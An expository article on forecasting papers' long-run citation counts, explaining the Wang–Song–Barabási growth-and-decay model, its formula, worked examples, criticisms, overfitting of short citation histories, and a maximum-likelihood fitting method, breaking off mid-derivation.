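# Forecasting the long-run citations of individual papers: growth-and-decay models and tests of their prediction envelopes

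## What is forecast, and from what data

A citation is a reference from one scholarly work to an earlier one. Databases record citations, so anyone can count how many a paper has received, and committees consult these counts when they hire, promote, fund and award prizes. But the counts take decades to build up, and committees have to decide sooner. Long-run citation forecasting tries to predict a paper's total citations at age thirty, say, from those it receives in its first five or ten years. *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (Wang et al., 2013) proposed the best-known method, the Wang–Song–Barabási model, in which a paper gains citations faster the more it already has and more slowly as it ages.

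Forecasts start from a paper's citation history, which is the dates or yearly counts of the citations it has received since publication. Redner's *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review* prints a sample of such data, including a 1979 article in *Physical Review B* that later papers in the same family of journals cited in 1981, 1985, 1988, 1991 and 2000. The article's cumulative citations up to time t after publication, written c(t), reach one at age two, two at six, three at nine, four at twelve and five at twenty-one. For papers with more citations, yearly totals are easier to handle. *Is scientific literature subject to a 'sell-by-date'?* (Costas, van Leeuwen and van Raan, 2009) gives the example of a 2002 paper with 25 citations by 2008, excluding self-citations.

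| | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations in the year | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Cumulative citations | 0 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 20 | 23 | 25 |

A forecaster has only the left-hand part of such a table, which covers the first years of a paper's history. These years are the training period, and the forecaster uses them to estimate a model's parameters. The horizon is the paper's age at which the forecast applies. Wang et al. used training periods of five and ten years and a horizon of thirty years, so their forecasts reached 25 or 20 years past the training data. They chose papers old enough that the true counts at age thirty were already recorded.

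The simplest forecast is the no-change forecast, which assumes that the citation count at the horizon will equal the count at the end of the training period. For the paper in the table, with training up to 2006, it gives 20 for the end of 2008, against an actual 25. For the 1979 article, five years of training give a forecast of one, against an actual count of five at twenty-one years. Cumulative counts cannot fall, so the no-change forecast is never too high. It is sometimes right and often too low. Because it has no parameters to estimate, a model that does have them should be expected to predict better.

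### The usual course of citations

Averaged over many papers, the yearly citation rate rises quickly after publication, peaks around the second or third year and then drops. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *The Science of Science*, call this pattern "jump-decay". Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues (2015), in *Attention decay in science*, found the same pattern in several disciplines, with the decline usually fitted better by an exponential curve than by a power law.

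How quickly yearly citations decline matters a good deal to a thirty-year forecast. Redner found that in the *Physical Review* journals, yearly citations to older papers, taken together, decline slowly between the ages of two and twenty, roughly in inverse proportion to age. At that rate, papers receive about one and a half times as many citations between the ages of five and twenty as between two and five (the logarithm of 20/5 is 1.39, that of 5/2 is 0.92). An exponential decline leaves far fewer citations for the later decades. Two curves can therefore agree closely over a training period and diverge long before the forecast ends.

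Citation patterns also differ between fields. *Bibliometric benchmarking across astronomy journals* (2025) found that citations per paper in eight leading astronomy journals typically climb for several years and then level off, so a window of about a decade suits the field better than a very short one. Patterns also change over time, but researchers disagree about the direction. Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues concluded that papers now fade faster than they used to. In *The Gerontocratization of Science*, Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024) instead concluded that the average time to the peak lengthened by 1.5 years between the 1980s and the 1990s, and that the decline afterwards slowed as well. They used each paper's share of its discipline's citations in a given year, which corrects for the growth of the literature, and kept only papers with at least ten citations. Growth also matters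 in the earlier study, where the rate of decline hardly changed once the researchers measured time in papers published instead of years. Either way, a typical curve for physics papers from the 1960s may not fit a paper published today.

The citation histories of individual papers can differ greatly from the average. *On the categorization of scientific citation profiles in computer sciences* (2015) smoothed the histories of more than 1.5 million papers over five years, then sorted them by the number and position of their peaks. Only 25.2% had the textbook shape, with a single peak after the first year but within the first five, followed by a decline. Another 23.5% had several peaks, 3.7% had a single late peak, 1.6% declined from the year after publication, and 1.2% were still rising when the record ended. The remaining 44.8% mostly received less than one citation a year, too few to show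 a shape. Excluding this last group, a little under half of the papers had the textbook shape.

Costas and colleagues classified 8.3 million papers with at least five citations each as "normal" (70%), "delayed" (20%) or "flash in the pan" (10%). The categories depend on when a paper reaches half of its citations compared with others in its field and year. A paper is normal if it falls between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and ties count as normal, so the normal group is large partly because of how it is defined. Papers in that group do not necessarily follow the same citation curve.

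The timing of citations varies widely among papers in the physics journals. Redner reports that citations to the two 1974 papers announcing the J/ψ particle came at an average age of less than three years, while yearly citations to Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 paper on the theory of electrons in matter were still rising after nearly forty years. A few papers get little notice for decades. The average age of a citation is 6.2 years across the whole collection, 11.7 years for papers with more than 100 citations and 18.9 years for the eleven papers with more than 1,000. The papers whose future counts are most worth knowing therefore tend to have the most citations still to come when a five-year training period ends.

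### Skewed counts

Citation counts are heavily skewed, with a few papers cited far more than the average. *Citation Statistics From 110 Years of Physical Review* (Redner, 2005) examined 353,268 *Physical Review* papers published up to mid-2003. The mean was 8.8 citations. Nearly 70% of the papers had fewer than ten, 2.3% had more than 50, and the most-cited paper had 3,227. *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (Shaw, Novacescu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar skew in astronomy, where about 10% of the papers based on data from each space telescope mission drew most of the citations.

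The mean of such counts describes hardly any of the papers. Suppose one journal publishes four papers with 13, 1, 1 and 1 citations, and another publishes four with 4 citations each. Both journals average four citations per paper, yet a paper drawn at random from the first has more citations than one from the second only a quarter of the time. *The skewness of computer science* (2009) uses an example of this kind to argue for the median, the count with half of the papers above it and half below.

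The same difficulty affects the scoring of forecasts. If a method forecasts five citations too many for each of 99 papers and 495 too few for the hundredth, its average error is zero, even though it was wrong about every paper, including the highly cited one. Tests of citation forecasts need to measure the error for individual papers, and to treat large and small counts separately.

### The Physical Review corpus

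Testing a forecast at thirty years requires unbroken citation records that span much longer than that. Wang et al. ran their main tests on the *Physical Review* corpus, which contains the papers in the American Physical Society's family of journals and the citations among them. Their version has 463,348 papers from all areas of physics, published between 1893 and 2010.

The corpus includes only citations from journals in the *Physical Review* family, so it omits those from *Nature* or a chemistry journal. Redner, who analysed an earlier release, cites a finding that highly cited papers typically have three to five times as many total citations as internal ones. In his own check of top-cited particle-physics papers, internal citations made up between 19% and 36% of the total. A forecast of 50 citations at age thirty therefore covers only citations from within the family, and the full count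 for a highly cited paper might be 150 to 250.

The share of a paper's citations that come from within the corpus can change over the paper's life, so multiplying internal citations by a constant may not give the total. When an idea from physics moves into biology or engineering, internal citations can fall while the total rises. A model that correctly forecasts the fall will then be wrong about the paper's wider use.

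The journals have also been growing. After the disruption of the Second World War, the number of articles they published each year doubled about every fifteen years. Thirty years after a paper from the early 1960s appeared, roughly four times as many articles that could cite it were being published each year. This growth raises the citation rates of old papers even as interest in them fades.

Wang et al. narrowed the data further by testing their forecasts on papers from the 1960s that had gathered at least ten citations within five years, which left 4,492 papers. Most *Physical Review* papers still had fewer than ten citations in 2003. The cutoff is sensible because one or two citations give a model almost no data to fit, but the results apply only to papers that were already well cited.

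### Fit, forecast and stated uncertainty

When someone reports that a model "predicts" citations, it is worth asking which of three questions the evidence answers.

- Does the curve fit the past? The analyst takes a complete history, adjusts the parameters until the curve lies as close to it as possible, and measures the remaining gap. No forecasting is involved, because the analyst has the whole answer in view.
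- Does it forecast the future? Now the analyst hides everything after the training period, estimates the parameters from what is left, and compares the result with the actual count at the horizon. A curve flexible enough to follow thirty years of data may go badly astray with only five to guide it.
- Is its stated uncertainty right? A forecast of "80 citations, give or take 20" can fail on the 20 as well as on the 80.

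An invented example illustrates the terms needed for the last question. Four people forecast the year-30 citation counts of the same ten papers. For each paper, each person gives a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the actual count.

| Forecaster | Ranges | Papers inside | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 to 1,000 for every paper | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Ben | 10 to 110 for every paper | 8 of 10 | 80% |
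| Carla | a separate range for each paper, 20 wide on average | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Dev | a separate range for each paper, 4 wide on average | 3 of 10 | 30% |

Coverage is the share of papers whose actual count falls inside the forecast range. Ann has the highest coverage, but her ranges are so wide that her forecasts are useless. Calibration is the agreement between coverage and the stated probability. Ben and Carla are well calibrated, since they stated 80% and 80% of the counts fell inside their ranges. Ann's ranges are too wide for their stated probability, and Dev's are far too narrow. Sharpness is the narrowness of the ranges. Dev's forecasts are the sharpest but the least trustworthy. Carla's are the best of the four because they are as well calibrated as Ben's, with ranges a fifth as wide.

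Ten papers are too few to test whether 80% prediction ranges are calibrated. If the papers' citation counts are independent, calibrated ranges will contain all ten counts about one time in nine.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, say that forecasts should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration, and they use a simulation to show why calibration alone is not enough. In each of 10,000 rounds, the state of an imaginary weather system is drawn at random, followed by an outcome that scatters around it. One forecaster knows the current state and issues the right distribution. Another ignores it and always issues the same broad long-run distribution. Both pass the standard calibration check. Ben is like the second forecaster, because he gives every paper the same range, one that covers most papers. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues,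 in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, therefore call a method sharp only if its ranges are narrower on average than those of such a naive forecast.

### Journals and early counts as shortcuts

A journal's impact factor is a poor substitute for modelling an individual paper's citations. It is roughly the average number of citations that the journal's recent papers receive within two years of publication. A decade later, papers from the same journal can have anything from one citation to thousands. Only about a third of articles are likely to reach their own journal's impact factor, according to *The Journal Impact Factor* (2018). The average is usually said to be unrepresentative because citations are skewed, but *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles* (2017) points out that the cause is their spread. A perfectly symmetrical distribution would leave the average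 just as unrepresentative if it were wide enough.

The journal a paper appears in offers some clue to its future citations. Vincent Larivière and Yves Gingras compared identical papers published in two journals and found that the copy in the journal with the higher impact factor received, on average, twice as many citations. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) notes an argument that, for very recent papers in some fields, the impact factor is a better guide than the paper's own citation count, which has had no time to grow. That argument is much weaker once a paper has a few years of citations.

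The other shortcut is the early citation count, which for most papers correlates with the later one. Wang et al. took papers published in 1990 by the biology journal *Cell*, the multidisciplinary *PNAS* and *Physical Review B*, selected those with five to nine citations after two years, and followed them for twenty years after publication. The spread in their counts grew faster than the average, so the standard deviation divided by the mean rose with time. In the *Physical Review* corpus, the link between early and late counts breaks down for the most cited papers. Those with 400 or more citations after thirty years had fewer after two years than their later counts would suggest.

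A citation count doesn't show when the citations arrived. Two papers may each have seven citations five years after publication, even though one received six of them in the first two years and the other received six in the last two. The no-change forecast is the same for both papers, but a model of the whole citation history can produce different forecasts if five years of dates are enough to distinguish a paper whose citation rate has peaked from one whose rate is still rising.

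## The growth-and-decay model and its formula

In the Wang–Song–Barabási model, the rate at which a paper gains citations depends on its past citations, its age, and its appeal to the researchers who might cite it. Adding up this rate over time gives a formula for cumulative citations, with three numbers to estimate for each paper.

### Preferential attachment

Preferential attachment is the tendency of papers with more citations to attract new ones faster. Redner notes that Derek de Solla Price coined an earlier name for it, cumulative advantage. In Price's 1976 model, which *Recency predicts bursts* (2019) summarises, a paper's chance of gaining a citation is proportional to the number it already has plus a constant. Without the constant, a paper with no citations could never get its first.

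Wang and Barabási point out that researchers often find papers in the reference lists of other papers. A paper with twice as many citations appears in twice as many lists, so researchers are about twice as likely to come across it, even if they never look up citation counts. One misprinted reference to a well-known paper turned up 78 times, which suggests that some authors copy references without checking them.

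In the first version of their paper, Wang et al. grouped *Physical Review* papers by how many citations they had at the start of a year, then counted how many more they received during it. The average number of new citations rose linearly with the number a paper already had, as the model assumes. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) argues that the citation networks used to validate the model show nonlinear attachment instead. Allowing for this would require another parameter, which would make the model too complicated, according to the 2018 paper. If the relationship is nonlinear, the existing parameters have to compensate when someone fits the model to a real paper.

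### Ageing

Papers attract less notice as newer work absorbs or replaces their ideas. The model represents this with a lognormal curve, which is an ordinary bell curve drawn over the logarithm of time:

P(t) = 1/(√(2π) σt) × exp(−(ln t − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here t is the time since publication. On an ordinary time axis, the curve rises steeply, peaks early and falls away with a long tail, and the area under it is 1. The immediacy, μ, is the centre of the bell curve on the logarithmic scale and sets when most of the citations come. A larger μ means later citations, although the name suggests the opposite. The longevity, σ, is the width of the bell curve and sets how spread out in time the citations are.

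To separate the effect of age from that of preferential attachment, Wang et al. took papers with exactly twenty earlier citations and recorded how old each was when it was cited again. These ages followed a lognormal curve, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve. Yin and Wang (2017), in *The Time Dimension of Science*, found a similar result in the Web of Science, which covers all disciplines. They took all the papers published in a given year and corrected their later citations for the growth in the number of papers and references. A lognormal curve fitted the corrected citations best.

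Dashun Wang is an author of both studies, so the second is not fully independent of the first. The model requires each paper's own citations to follow a lognormal curve, but both studies pool many papers, and a lognormal curve for the pool does not show that each paper follows one.

### Fitness

Two papers of the same age, with the same number of citations, can gain new ones at different rates. The model gives each paper a fitness, η, to account for the difference. Wang et al. describe fitness as the research community's collective response to a paper. They infer it from the paper's citations rather than measuring novelty or importance directly, so it would be circular to say that a paper was cited a lot because its fitness was high.

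Fitness comes from the earlier Bianconi–Barabási model, which multiplied it by the number of existing citations but had no ageing. In that model, a new paper with high fitness can overtake an older one, but a paper's citations never level off. Adding ageing makes them level off.

### From the rate to the formula

Wang et al. multiply the three factors together and write a paper's chance of being cited at time t as proportional to η × c × P(t), where c is its citation count so far. The formula they arrive at, however, belongs to a slightly different rate, which adds a constant m to c:

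dc/dt = λP(t)(c + m)

The left-hand side is the number of new citations per unit of time. The relative fitness is λ = ηβ/A, where η is the paper's fitness, β is the growth rate of the literature, and A is a constant that reflects competition from all other papers. As the literature grows, more new papers can cite an old one, but more papers also compete for those citations. In the model these two effects cancel, so the citation rate depends on the paper's age and not on the calendar year.

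The equation takes three steps to solve.

1. Divide both sides by c + m, which puts everything about citations on the left: dc/(c + m) = λP(t) dt.
2. Add up both sides from publication, when c = 0, to time t. The left side becomes ln((c + m)/m). The right side becomes λ times the area under P up to time t, which is Φ((ln t − μ)/σ).
3. Take exponentials to remove the logarithm, then solve for c.

The result is the model's formula for cumulative citations:

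c(t) = m[exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c(t) | Cumulative citations at time t | Output of the formula |
| t | Time since publication | In days or years |
| λ | Relative fitness: how many citations the paper finally collects | Estimated for each paper |
| μ | Immediacy: when most of them come | Estimated for each paper |
| σ | Longevity: how spread out in time they are | Estimated for each paper |
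| m | A constant added to every paper's count | 30 for all papers |
| Φ(x) | The share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x | From 0 to 1, with Φ(0) = 0.5 |

Wang et al. describe m as the average number of references in a new paper. A value of 30 is too high for the *Physical Review* corpus, which leaves out references to other journals, though it is plausible for a whole reference list. *Modeling and Predicting Popularity Dynamics via Reinforced Poisson Processes* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2014) reports 4,710,547 citations in the corpus, or about ten references per paper.

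Shen and colleagues treat every paper as if it started with m extra citations. When m is 30, and age and fitness are equal, a paper with ten real citations attracts new ones only a third faster than a paper with none (40 against 30), while a paper with 300 attracts them eleven times as fast as a paper with none. Preferential attachment therefore makes little difference to the typical *Physical Review* paper but greatly affects the few that are highly cited. For a paper with λ below 0.25, which will end up with fewer than nine citations, it adds at most about one citation in total.

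### Guo and Suo's objection

Guo and Suo (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"*, argued that the model contains a mistake. If the rate is proportional to c alone, a new paper with no citations has a rate of zero, so it never gains any. They showed this by following the derivation in Wang et al.'s supplement, which writes c as m(f − 1), with f equal to 1 at publication. Under the stated rate, f stays at 1 and every paper's final count is zero, which contradicts the published formula.

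They are right about the rate as Wang et al. wrote it, but the formula does not have this problem. Differentiating it gives a rate of λP(t) × m exp(λΦ), which equals λP(t)(c + m). A paper with no citations yet therefore has a rate of λP(t)m, which is above zero. Wang et al. mistakenly left m out when stating the assumption, and putting it back changes neither the formula nor any number calculated from it.

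Shen and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the 2013 paper, had already written the rate with c + m in January 2014, four months before the comment. Leaving out m still makes the derivation confusing to follow. A table in the first version of the 2013 paper puts the rate without m beside the solution with it. Wang and Barabási also leave m out of the rate in their 2021 book, a few pages after explaining why Price's model needs a constant.

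### A worked example

Wang et al. fitted the formula to one *Physical Review* paper and obtained λ = 2.87, μ = 7.38 and σ = 1.2. The value of μ makes sense only if time is in days, because with time in years the formula would predict 0.04 citations for the paper at age thirty.

Five years is 1,826 days, which has a natural logarithm of 7.51. Subtracting 7.38 and dividing by 1.2 gives 0.108. The share of a standard bell curve to the left of 0.108 is 0.543, and multiplying this by 2.87 gives 1.559. The exponential of 1.559 is 4.753. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 30 gives 113 citations.

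| Age | Φ | Cumulative citations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.11 | 11 |
| 2 years | 0.26 | 33 |
| 3 years | 0.38 | 58 |
| 5 years | 0.54 | 113 |
| 10 years | 0.75 | 231 |
| 20 years | 0.90 | 364 |
| 30 years | 0.95 | 422 |
| No limit | 1 | 499 |

Changing the time unit from days to years lowers μ by the natural logarithm of 365.25, or 5.90, to 1.48 and leaves λ and σ the same. Values of μ from different studies can therefore be compared directly only if they use the same unit.

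The example also shows that growth and decay can nearly cancel. Between the ages of one and ten, the ageing curve P(t) falls to about a sixth of its height, while c + m rises slightly more than sixfold, from 41 to 261. As a result, the paper is gaining about 18 citations a year at age one and 20 a year at age ten.

In between, the rate peaks at about 27 citations a year, shortly after four years from publication. The ageing curve alone peaks after one year. In Wang et al.'s formula, the time to the citation peak depends on λ and σ as well as μ, although they say that μ governs it.

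### Ultimate impact

As time goes on without limit, Φ approaches 1 and the formula settles at a final value, which Wang et al. call the ultimate impact:

c∞ = m(exp(λ) − 1)

In the model, a paper's final citation count does not depend on its immediacy or longevity, so two papers with the same λ finish with the same number of citations, even if one collects them in five years and the other in fifty. With m = 30, a λ of 1 gives 51.5 citations, a λ of 2 gives 192 and a λ of 3 gives 573.

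Because ultimate impact depends exponentially on λ, a small error in λ produces a larger error in the predicted impact. If the λ of the worked example were 10% higher, the ultimate impact would be 675 instead of 499, an increase of 35%. This becomes a serious problem when λ has to be estimated from only a few years of citations.

The value of λ also depends on the choice of m. Shen and colleagues tested values of m from 10 to 50 in a later version of the model, using 3,242 papers from the 1960s. As m increased, the average λ fell from 1.47 to 0.55, but the average forecast error rose only from 7.62% to 7.85%. Putting the average λ into the formula for ultimate impact gives 33 citations when m is 10 and 37 when m is 50. This supports Wang et al.'s statement that their results do not depend on m, but a value of λ can be interpreted only if m is also given.

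It is less clear that a paper has an ultimate impact at all. Yin and Wang found that papers published in 1970 received 7.87% more citations in 2013 than in 2006, even though their citations should have been declining by then. Papers from nearly every other year they examined showed a similar upturn once they were old enough. One reason is that reference lists have been getting longer, which increases the total number of citations. The 2013 formula omits this growth because it keeps m constant. When Yin and Wang multiplied the lognormal curve by the measured growth in references, they reproduced the upturn.

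After that, yearly citations to old papers depend on how reference lists grow. If the number of references per paper grows exponentially, the growth eventually outweighs the ageing, and yearly citations to old papers rise without limit. If it grows more slowly, for example linearly, ageing eventually outweighs the growth and the total is finite. The total of 499 citations in the worked example therefore holds only if reference lists stay the same length. A forecast for age thirty depends less on this assumption and can be checked.

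### Impact time

Wang et al. also define an impact time, approximately exp(μ), as the time a paper takes to reach "the geometric mean of its final citations". This description is easier to understand if the head start m is added to the citation count c. The total, c + m, begins at m and ends at m exp(λ). At time exp(μ), Φ is exactly one half, so the total is m exp(λ/2), which is the geometric mean of those two values.

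The paper in the example has an impact time of 1,604 days, or 4.4 years. By then it has 96 citations, only 19% of its final 499, and it needs eleven years to reach half. Wang et al. present impact time as the time needed to collect the bulk of a paper's citations, which describes this case poorly. The share collected by the impact time is larger for less-cited papers. It is 38% when λ is 1 and approaches one half as λ approaches zero.

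Separating the number of citations from their timing can still be useful. Wang et al. fitted the same kind of curve to whole journals to find out why the impact factor of *Cell* fell from 38.7 in 1998 to around 30 over the next decade, while that of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 28.7 to 50.

| | *Cell*, 1996 | *Cell*, 2005 | *New England Journal of Medicine*, 1996 | *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2005 |
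|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate impact per paper | 366 | 573 | 300 | 812 |
| Impact time | 2.4 years | 4 years | about 3 years | about 3 years |

On these estimates, papers in both journals would eventually receive more citations than earlier papers, but those in *Cell* were collecting them later, and the impact factor counts only citations from the first two years. The explanation is plausible, but the totals for 2005 are forecasts, because papers from that year were at most eight years old when Wang et al. published in 2013.

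### One curve for 7,775 papers

The formula implies that, if the model is right, every paper's citation history follows the same curve after rescaling: Φ, which rises from 0 to 1. The rescaling uses each paper's own three parameters to replace time with (ln t − μ)/σ and citations with ln(1 + c/m)/λ.

The first version of the paper illustrates this with four *Physical Review* papers from 1964. One peaked early and then declined, one peaked late, one gained citations at a constant rate and one gained more each year. After rescaling, all four fell on the same curve. Wang et al. then did the same for papers published between 1950 and 1980. They refer to all such papers in the text, but the published graph shows the 7,775 that had more than thirty citations within thirty years. They also report that, after rescaling, papers published in 1990 by twelve prominent journals, including 842 from *Science*,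 fell close to a single curve.

The graph is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because each paper has three fitted parameters, or 23,325 for the 7,775 papers. A cumulative citation count starts at zero, can only rise and, for most papers, eventually flattens, so it has roughly the right shape before any fitting. Fitting λ adjusts the curve's height, μ shifts it sideways and σ stretches it. After those adjustments, many S-shaped curves would lie close together, so the graph tests only the finer detail of the shape.

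The collapse is weak evidence for the lognormal curve in particular, because a log-logistic curve can have nearly the same shape. Yin and Wang's survey of earlier work includes a study that used a log-logistic curve to describe the ages of citations. With its width suitably adjusted, the cumulative log-logistic curve stays within 0.01 of Φ everywhere. On a graph that runs from 0 to 1, the scatter of real citations would make the two almost impossible to tell apart. In the worked example, swapping one for the other changes the count at age thirty from 422 to about 414. The choice between them may not matter much when a full history is available.

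The rescaling also makes errors look small. If the paper in the worked example had 372 citations at age thirty, fifty fewer than the formula gives, its point on the rescaled graph would sit only 0.04 below the curve. Cumulative counts have a similar effect, because a year with unusually few citations barely changes a total built up over decades.

The collapse shows that not many papers had two separate waves of citations, or a long quiet spell followed by a sudden rise and an equally sudden stop, because no choice of the three parameters would bring such histories onto the curve. Wang and Barabási acknowledge that a large sample will include some irregular histories, and say that papers "largely follow" the curve. So the collapse is good evidence that one flexible formula can describe the histories of most well-cited physics papers after the fact.

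It is much weaker evidence that the three mechanisms behind the formula are the real causes, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. It is also weak evidence that the formula can forecast citations. When a paper's yearly citations are still rising, its data cover only the lower part of the curve, and the rest must be extrapolated from the fit. Wang et al. also estimated the parameters from decades of citations, whereas a forecaster has only those from the training period.

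### Papers of equal fitness in three journals

Wang et al. give a second demonstration with the 1990 papers in *Cell*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review B*. They estimated λ for each paper, selected those with a λ near 1 and followed their citations for twenty years. From the second to the fourth year, the papers in *Cell* had somewhat more citations than the others, and those in *Physical Review B* had fewer. By the twentieth year the three groups had similar numbers of citations, and the spread across papers had shrunk relative to the average. The model gives all of these papers the same final total of 51.5 citations.

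By contrast, papers chosen for their similar citation counts after two years had increasingly different counts afterward. Wang et al. conclude that λ and ultimate impact measure a paper's long-term impact regardless of its journal, but that early citations lack predictive power.

Two hypothetical papers illustrate this convergence. Both have λ = 1 and σ = 1, but one has an impact time of 3.0 years (μ = 7, with time measured in days) and the other 8.2 years (μ = 8). After two years the formula gives the first paper 12 citations and the second 2.5, nearly a fivefold difference. After twenty years it gives them 49 and 38. The relative gap narrows because the first paper has almost finished collecting citations while the second is still gaining them.

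The comparison with early counts is unfair, however, because Wang et al. estimated λ from the papers' recorded histories, including the later years in which the counts converge. In the model, λ alone determines the final count, so choosing papers with equal λ comes close to choosing papers that ended up with equal counts. The counts after two years were at least available before the end.

The result is some evidence that the formula fits, because if it fitted badly, papers with the same estimated λ could have had quite different counts after twenty years. The result also suggests that journals differ in how quickly their papers collect citations, even among papers that end up with similar totals. But a λ fitted to a paper's full history only describes citations it has already received. A committee could have used λ to predict later citations only if it had been estimated from the paper's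 first few years.

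## Estimating a paper's parameters from a few years of citations

A forecaster has to estimate λ, μ and σ for a five-year-old paper from only five years of citations. Wang et al. fitted their example paper by least squares, which finds the curve closest to the paper's cumulative counts. Shen and colleagues, in their later version of the model, used maximum likelihood, which finds the parameters that make the actual citation dates most probable. The choice of method affects how reliable the stated uncertainty is, but neither method compensates for a short citation record.

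### Least squares on cumulative counts

In least squares fitting, a computer searches for the λ, μ and σ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the actual cumulative count and the formula's count at each date in the history. This is quick, and the resulting curve usually looks good on a graph.

*Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues, 2015) points out that least squares assumes independent errors, which cumulative counts do not have. If two more papers had happened to cite the 2002 paper from the first section in 2004, its total for that year would have been 11 instead of 9, and every later total, through the end of its record in 2008, would also have been two higher. Least squares would treat this single accident as five separate signs that the curve should be higher.

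In *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, Penner, Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between a cumulative total at age t and the same total Δt years later. If yearly increases are independent and equally variable, the correlation is √(t/(t + Δt)). Between ages four and five, it is √(4/5), or about 0.89. Their main subject was the h-index, a measure of a researcher's citation record, but they say that total citations have the same built-in correlation.

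Epidemiologists fit similar curves to case counts, and they have measured the errors that come from fitting cumulative counts. King and colleagues simulated 500 sets of outbreak data at each of three noise levels. They then estimated how many people one case infects at the start of an outbreak, first from weekly cases and then from cumulative cases. Both sets of estimates were about right on average, but the 99% confidence intervals from cumulative cases contained the true value only about 25% of the time. The cumulative fits also greatly underestimated the noise, because adding up the cases had smoothed it out.

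Published studies show a similar difference. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compared 16 published estimates of the same quantity, and the median interval was about 85% narrower for models fitted to cumulative counts. Other differences between the models may explain some of that gap. *Comparative Analysis of Practical Identifiability Methods for an SEIR Model* (2024) simulated epidemics and found that cumulative cases were enough to estimate only the transmission rate, while counts of new cases were enough to estimate more parameters.

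Least squares on cumulative citations should also give ranges that are too narrow, because the problem comes from adding up the counts, as it does for epidemics. The effect may be larger or smaller for citations. Fitting the new citations in each year would avoid the problem. Maximum likelihood on citation dates also avoids it, because it treats each citation as one event.

### Two curves that agree for five years

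Very different sets of parameters can fit a short citation history almost equally well. The two hypothetical papers below use m = 30, with time measured in years.

| Age | Cumulative citations with λ = 2, μ = 1.6, σ = 1.0 | Cumulative citations with λ = 5, μ = 2.75, σ = 1.365 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 3 |
| 2 years | 13 | 12 |
| 3 years | 26 | 23 |
| 4 years | 39 | 36 |
| 5 years | 52 | 52 |
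| 10 years | 107 | 162 |
| 20 years | 158 | 492 |
| 30 years | 176 | 884 |
| No limit | 192 | 4,422 |

Through year five, the curves are never more than about three citations apart. By year thirty, one count is five times the other.

This happens because the formula depends on λ only through the product λΦ. At age five, the first paper (λ = 2) is about halfway through its ageing curve (Φ ≈ 0.5), and the second (λ = 5) is about a fifth of the way through (Φ ≈ 0.2). The product is about 1 for both, so both papers have about 30(e − 1), or 52, citations. A later and wider ageing curve can always offset a higher λ in this way, at least for a while.

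The yearly counts hardly help to distinguish the two curves. In the fifth year, the first paper should get about 13 citations and the second about 16, but a yearly count of that size varies by about four by chance. Even with the exact date of every citation, if the citations follow the first curve, its likelihood after five years is typically only about one and a half times that of the second. The forecaster needs to know whether the paper's yearly citations have peaked. On the first curve they peaked shortly after year four, and on the second they will peak at about year twenty-nine.

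Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe the same difficulty for S-shaped curves in general. Early data reveal much about how fast a curve is growing but very little about where it will level off. They mapped the fitting error for every combination of final level and turning point. At first a vast range of combinations fit equally well, then a long "trench" of them did, and a clear best fit emerged only once much more of the curve was available. In a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real turning point arrived. For a citation history, the turning point is the peak in yearly citations.

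In a more systematic test, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026, *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*) simulated a growth curve that levels off at 20,000, added noise to make 500 versions of it, and fitted longer and longer stretches of each. Of the three parameters, the final level was the hardest to estimate. With noisier data, its uncertainty could increase as growth began to slow, then dropped sharply once the fit included data from after the peak. Some narrow intervals missed the true value.

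A flexible model fitted to a short history is therefore prone to overfitting, where its parameters match the noise and its forecasts are poor. If the first paper happens to get 16 citations in its fifth year instead of 13, the best fit may move much closer to the second curve, and the forecast for age thirty may rise by hundreds of citations.

This can happen even when a model fits the training period closely. In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) fitted the Wang–Song–Barabási model and two others to the first ten years of four physics papers that each had about 210 citations by age fifty. All three models fitted the training years very well, but for one of the papers, all three gave badly wrong long-term forecasts.

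Extreme estimates led to an exchange in *Science* in 2014. Jian Wang, Yajun Mei and Diana Hicks reported very large errors from the 2013 model, and *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* attributed these errors to overfitting.

### The reinforced Poisson process

Shen and colleagues treat each citation as a random event. In a Poisson process, events occur at random at a given rate. Their process is "reinforced" because each citation raises the rate of later ones. Between citation number i − 1 and citation number i, the rate is

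λP(t)(m + i − 1)

This is the rate from the previous section, λP(t)(c + m), with the actual count in place of a smooth curve. It gives old and recent citations equal weight. Bao, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling and Predicting Popularity Dynamics of Microblogs using Self-Excited Hawkes Processes*, instead used a model in which the effect of each event fades. Their model had lower errors on 5,670 posts from the Chinese network Sina Weibo, but they did not test it on citations.

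To estimate the parameters, Shen and colleagues write down the probability of the whole citation history. Let T be the end of the training period, n the number of citations by then, and t₁ to tₙ their dates. Let F(t) be short for Φ((ln t − μ)/σ), the share of the ageing curve that has passed by time t. Each citation contributes the rate at the moment it arrived. Each gap between citations contributes the probability that nothing arrived during it, and so does the stretch from the last citation to T. Multiplying all of these gives the likelihood:

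L = [product over all n citations of λP(tᵢ)(m + i − 1)] × exp(−λX)

where

X = (m + n)F(T) − [F(t₁) + … + F(tₙ)]

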